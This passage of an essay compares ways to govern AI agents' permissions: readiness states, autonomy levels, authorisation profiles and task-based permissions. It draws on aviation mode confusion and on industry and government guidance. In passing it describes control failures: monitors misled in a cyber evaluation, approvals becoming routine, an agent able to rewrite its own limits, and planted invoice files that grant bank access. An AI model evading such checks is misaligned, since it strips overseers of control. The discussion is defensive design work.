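With invented values of 1, 20 and 5, this becomes 20 − 19*s* < 5, so at least 79% of users would have to keep the strict setting. If *h*ₒ were 10 instead of 20, the figure would fall to 56%. A vendor could estimate *s* by randomly assigning new users different defaults and counting how many keep them.

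The best way to raise *s* is to choose a default that still lets the agent do something useful. For example, an assistant that can draft payments but not release them can still do most of the bookkeeping. If it instead stopped with an error at every invoice, its owner would be tempted to grant it every permission.

### Four names or thousands of permissions

An agent with 40 tools, each either allowed or not, has 2⁴⁰ possible sets of permissions, or about 1.1 trillion. Four yes-or-no conditions have only 16 combinations. Sixteen combinations are easier to discuss in a meeting, but that doesn't prove they lead to better decisions.

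*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for ExxonMobil's AI agents with five levels of permitted autonomy. The company kept the list short because lawyers and risk specialists review agents alongside engineers, and Zheng and colleagues expect such a mixed group to apply a complicated scheme inconsistently or ignore it. They report that five levels have worked well in practice, but they have yet to study how consistently different teams assign them.

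IMDA includes a case study of an even shorter list. Dayos, an automation company, built an agent for its internal IT requests and scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests automatically, diagnoses another 30% but needs an engineer's approval to act, and doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

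Three tiers are easy to remember, but they can hide differences between actions in the same tier. Dayos puts password resets and access requests in the automatic tier because it considers them fully reversible. The company can cancel access in seconds, but it can't undo the harm if an impostor has already read the files. The case study reports annual savings of $121,000 in licence costs but doesn't report how often the agent gave access to the wrong person.

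The four readiness states are a reasonable index to an agent's permissions, but they don't adequately replace reading the important ones.

### Which mode is it in?

Named states can also create a new mistake, in which someone understands every state but is wrong about which one is active. Human-factors researchers call this mode confusion, and much of the evidence for it comes from aircraft.

In an experiment Nadine Sarter and David Woods published in 1994, 20 experienced airline pilots flew a simulated Boeing 737 through tasks that tested their understanding of its automation. They handled routine tasks well, but many lost track of what the system was doing in unusual situations with little time to think. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Sarter and Woods argued that each added mode gives the operator more to learn and monitor. Modern systems are harder to monitor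 because they can change mode without a command from the pilot, for instance when the plane reaches a target altitude.

Confusion about which mode a system is in can have severe consequences. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg and 87 people died. One of the investigators' leading explanations was that the crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that read the entry as 3,300 feet per minute, a much steeper descent. The display showed "-3.3" in one mode and "-33" in the other.

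Coding agents have some of the same features. In Claude Code, approving a plan can also switch the agent to auto mode, and repeated blocks can switch it back to asking the user. Mallah likewise lists mode confusion among the industrial automation problems that agent designers should study.

Adding four readiness states to a product's existing modes could make this worse. Claude Code, for example, has six permission modes, which matter only while the agent is executing. Users would have to keep apart nine situations instead of six, because the three other states would be added to the six modes of executing.

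Sarter and Woods's work suggests that, to limit the confusion, the product should announce every change it makes by itself and describe the current state by its consequences. For example, "Can read invoices and draft payments" is harder to misread than "credentialed". The risk is probably smaller for an office manager with four states than for a pilot, because a cockpit has many more modes and pilots often have only seconds to respond. But pilots train for years, and the manager may have had the assistant for only a few days.

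### Labels that replace checks

A record can still list an agent as having no credentials months after someone has pasted a key into its settings. This is worse than having no record, because people who trust it stop checking whether the agent has credentials. Something similar happened in Anthropic's cyber evaluations, where a statement that Claude was in a simulation misled both the model and the monitors that later reviewed its work.

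Approval steps can weaken in the same way. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) warns that frequent checkpoints may become routine approvals when there are more actions than people can review carefully. It suggests rotating approvers and regularly testing them on cases with known answers. If a state's entry condition is a signature, the people who sign would need the same rotation and testing.

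Software can prevent stale labels by working out an agent's state from current facts. An agent is credentialed if the bank accepts its key today, whatever its settings page shows. IMDA recommends trying disallowed actions before deployment to confirm that the restrictions work. If the building firm's record lists the assistant as unable to release payments, someone can test this by having it try to release one dollar to the firm's own second account. The record should then show the test date and the bank's refusal. Repeating the test after each update would catch a permission that had widened since.

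### Would task-based permissions make states unnecessary?

In May 2026, researchers, companies and government bodies met in Singapore to produce the consensus report that proposed task-based permissions. The report had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It divides the responsibility for limiting access: developers build the checks that run before a tool call, the organisation using the agent decides which actions need fresh authorisation, and cloud companies provide the isolated environments. The report uses lifecycle stages to organise its advice but doesn't treat them as rigid categories, because agents blur the line between development and use.

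If task-based permissions worked perfectly, they would turn one step of the ladder around. Instead of needing credentials before it could execute, an agent would have them only while it was executing:

credentialed ⇒ executing

Agents would no longer sit idle while holding credentials. A fixed set of states that included that condition as a normal stage could even do harm by making a design fault look like an approved step.

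For now, the idle state is worth naming because so many agents are in it. Predicting a task's permissions is also still unreliable, as Noyan's tests showed. Even perfect prediction wouldn't determine who may start the agent. Someone who can choose the task can also choose its permissions, so the enabled condition would need a stronger safeguard. If the assistant receives bank access whenever it has an invoice to pay, anyone who can add a file to the invoices folder can give it that access.

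### Autonomy levels

Zheng and colleagues grade an agent's ability from C1 to C5 and, separately, its permission to act from A1 to A5. A C3 agent may operate at A3 at most.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Carry out a bounded task when someone calls it | Run the work themselves |
| A2, "instructions on" | Recommend, but not act | Make the decisions and carry them out |
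| A3, "eyes on" | Carry out several steps | Supervise, with approval, reversal or another way to limit the damage |
| A4, "mind on" | Pursue a goal within fixed limits | Set the goal and handle exceptions |
| A5, "mind off" | Make operating decisions under a policy | Write the policy |

Reviewers first assess the agent's ability, which sets the highest level available. They then consider the possible impact and whether anyone could reverse it, and choose a lower level if the risk is unacceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the team has to redesign the agent.

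ExxonMobil holds both of its example agents one level below their ability. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work at level A4 but is held at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The second helps engineers make decisions about oil and gas wells. It could work at A3 but only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down the well. The company can later raise or lower an agent's level without reassessing its ability.

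Even this short scale has a level out of order. An A1 agent can carry out a task, such as deleting a file, when someone calls it, but an A2 agent can only make recommendations, so A1 can permit more than A2.

Like other autonomy levels, these stay the same while an agent is idle or switched off. A company could use them alongside readiness states. The level would set how closely people supervise the work, and the states would show what the agent could currently do.

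### A written authorisation for each deployment

The World Economic Forum proposes a document, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, for each agent in each workflow. It has seven sections:

- the agent's identity and scope
- the systems, data and users involved
- what the agent may do, and which events need a checkpoint
- how software enforces the limits
- the evidence required before release or expansion
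- monitoring, incidents and changes
- approvals and the dates for renewing them

Every action is permitted, conditional or prohibited. Each event with serious consequences has a named approver. The organisation completes the profile in phases, and a "phase gate" at the end of each one stops the deployment until it meets specified conditions. For example, an agent can't go live until the organisation has tested ways to pause it, revoke its access and shut it down safely. Giving the agent more authority later requires new evidence and new approval.

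The profile also has a rule for agents that call other agents. The called agent may do only what both agents' profiles allow. If the bookkeeping assistant can draft payments but not release them, it can't get one released by asking an agent that can. This would block the simplest version of the two-agent fraud in which one agent drafts payments and another releases them. The rule wouldn't cover an agent that reads a false note without being called.

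This is the most complete of the alternatives, and it includes details that the four states leave out. But its phases describe the approval process rather than what the agent is doing. After release, the assistant stays in the "monitor and improve" phase whether it is paying a supplier or idle. A large company could add the current readiness state to the profile and have software keep it up to date, but a small building firm is unlikely to maintain seven sections. The Forum allows less detail for low-risk uses, but an assistant with bank access isn't low-risk just because the firm is small.

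### A ceiling on autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) propose a limit that no approval could lift. They oppose building systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, because such systems could override human control. They reviewed agent products and earlier research, and concluded that risks to people increase as users give up more control. They accept that more autonomous agents can be more helpful, but think that systems under partial human control balance benefits and risks better.

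Their scale has five levels, based on how much of a program the model controls. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. One level up, it chooses between paths a programmer wrote. At the top, it creates and runs new code.

Control over the program is a poor guide to authority. A short program that uses a model to check whether each invoice is genuine, and pays those that pass, is only one level from the bottom, but it could empty the building firm's account. A coding agent that writes programs in a sealed sandbox, with no keys, could do the firm much less harm.

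A ceiling is still useful for dangers that an entry condition can't manage. An entry condition relies on someone being able to reverse the decision later, and an agent that can rewrite its own limits may prevent that. The ceiling would rule out any agent that can change its own entry conditions, however carefully someone had approved it.

The alternatives would treat the same moment quite differently. On Wednesday night the assistant was idle, with the bank key in its settings:

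| Approach | What it controls | Effect on the idle bank key |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level | How closely people supervise | None, because the level is the same whether the agent runs or not |
| Authorisation profile | What one agent may do in one workflow | The profile should specify how the firm limits the key's scope and duration |
| Task-based permissions | What the current task needs | No task, so no key |
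| Ceiling on autonomy | What nobody should build | None, because the assistant doesn't write its own code |
| Readiness states | What can happen without a further decision | The safeguards for stored credentials apply |

### Government guidance

US standards work has concentrated on identity and authority. The law firm Pillsbury describes a concept paper from a NIST cybersecurity centre on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, as well as listening sessions for the finance, health care and education sectors. In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on how agents identify themselves and prove what they may do. This work is most relevant to the credentialed condition.

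Singapore's advice covers more of an agent's lifecycle. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced IMDA's framework in January, and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's tools and access at the planning stage, test it before deployment, introduce it gradually and monitor it afterwards. For OpenClaw, IMDA recommends using several agents with narrow roles instead of one with unrestricted access. It also recommends having the system enforce approval rules rather than relying on instructions in the prompt, which an agent may forget.

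The US practices for incidents and Singapore's framework are both guidance that organisations can adapt, which leaves room for different designs. But a company that buys agents from several vendors will have to translate between those designs. A shared meaning for words such as "enabled" would help even if each vendor kept its own safeguards.

### Four conditions without the ladder

A deployment could give up the ladder and keep the four conditions. Each would have its own safeguards and its own entry condition, and the safeguards would apply whenever the condition held, whatever the state of the other three. If *K* is the set of conditions that hold and *g*(*k*) is the set of safeguards for condition *k*, the agent's safeguards are:

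*G* = ⋃ *g*(*k*), for every *k* in *K*

This handles the cases that a strict ladder can't describe:

| Situation | With a strict ladder | With separate conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The firm deletes the assistant but the bank still accepts its key (0010) | The assistant looks absent, so nobody checks the key | The credential safeguards still apply |
| The manager disables the assistant during a task (1011) | No state fits | The credential and execution safeguards still apply |
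| The assistant works on a sample invoice without keys (1101) | The ladder forbids it | The execution safeguards apply, and there is no key to protect |

The last row describes a serious fault in the ladder. If an agent must have credentials before it can execute, its owner can't first try it without them, and such a trial is one of the easiest ways to find out whether to grant them.

The conditions still affect one another, as the trigger on the invoices folder showed. Mallah argues that autonomy, authority, reversibility and context should jointly determine how much oversight an agent gets. Separate conditions therefore also need rules for dangerous combinations, such as "if outsiders can start the agent, a person must release its payments". Four conditions form six pairs, so four sets of safeguards and at most six rules for pairs would cover most of what matters. Writing a separate policy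 for each of the 16 combinations would take more work and involve repetition.

The practical advantage of separate checks over a single combined risk score is that nobody has to find the right weights before the first accident. In one of Zabolotnii's tests on invented coding cases, a score with weights from a published example let through 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked and all 24 that needed a person's review. Once tuned with hindsight, the score gave the same results as separate checks.

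Dropping the ladder has drawbacks. An agent's owner has to read four answers instead of one word, and a beginner loses a sensible order in which to make decisions. An entry condition can restore the useful part of that order, for example by requiring an agent to complete a trial without keys before it receives any. This would have delayed the bookkeeping assistant's bank access by perhaps a day.

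Separate conditions therefore keep the main benefits claimed in the four premises, with less risk of ranking an idle agent that holds credentials below one running a harmless task. An experiment could test whether people would use them well. Researchers could describe the same 20 agents to three groups of office managers, using a ladder for one group, autonomy levels for another and the four conditions for the third, and ask each group which agents could move money that night. The number of wrong answers in each group would be better evidence than arguments about which scheme is simpler.
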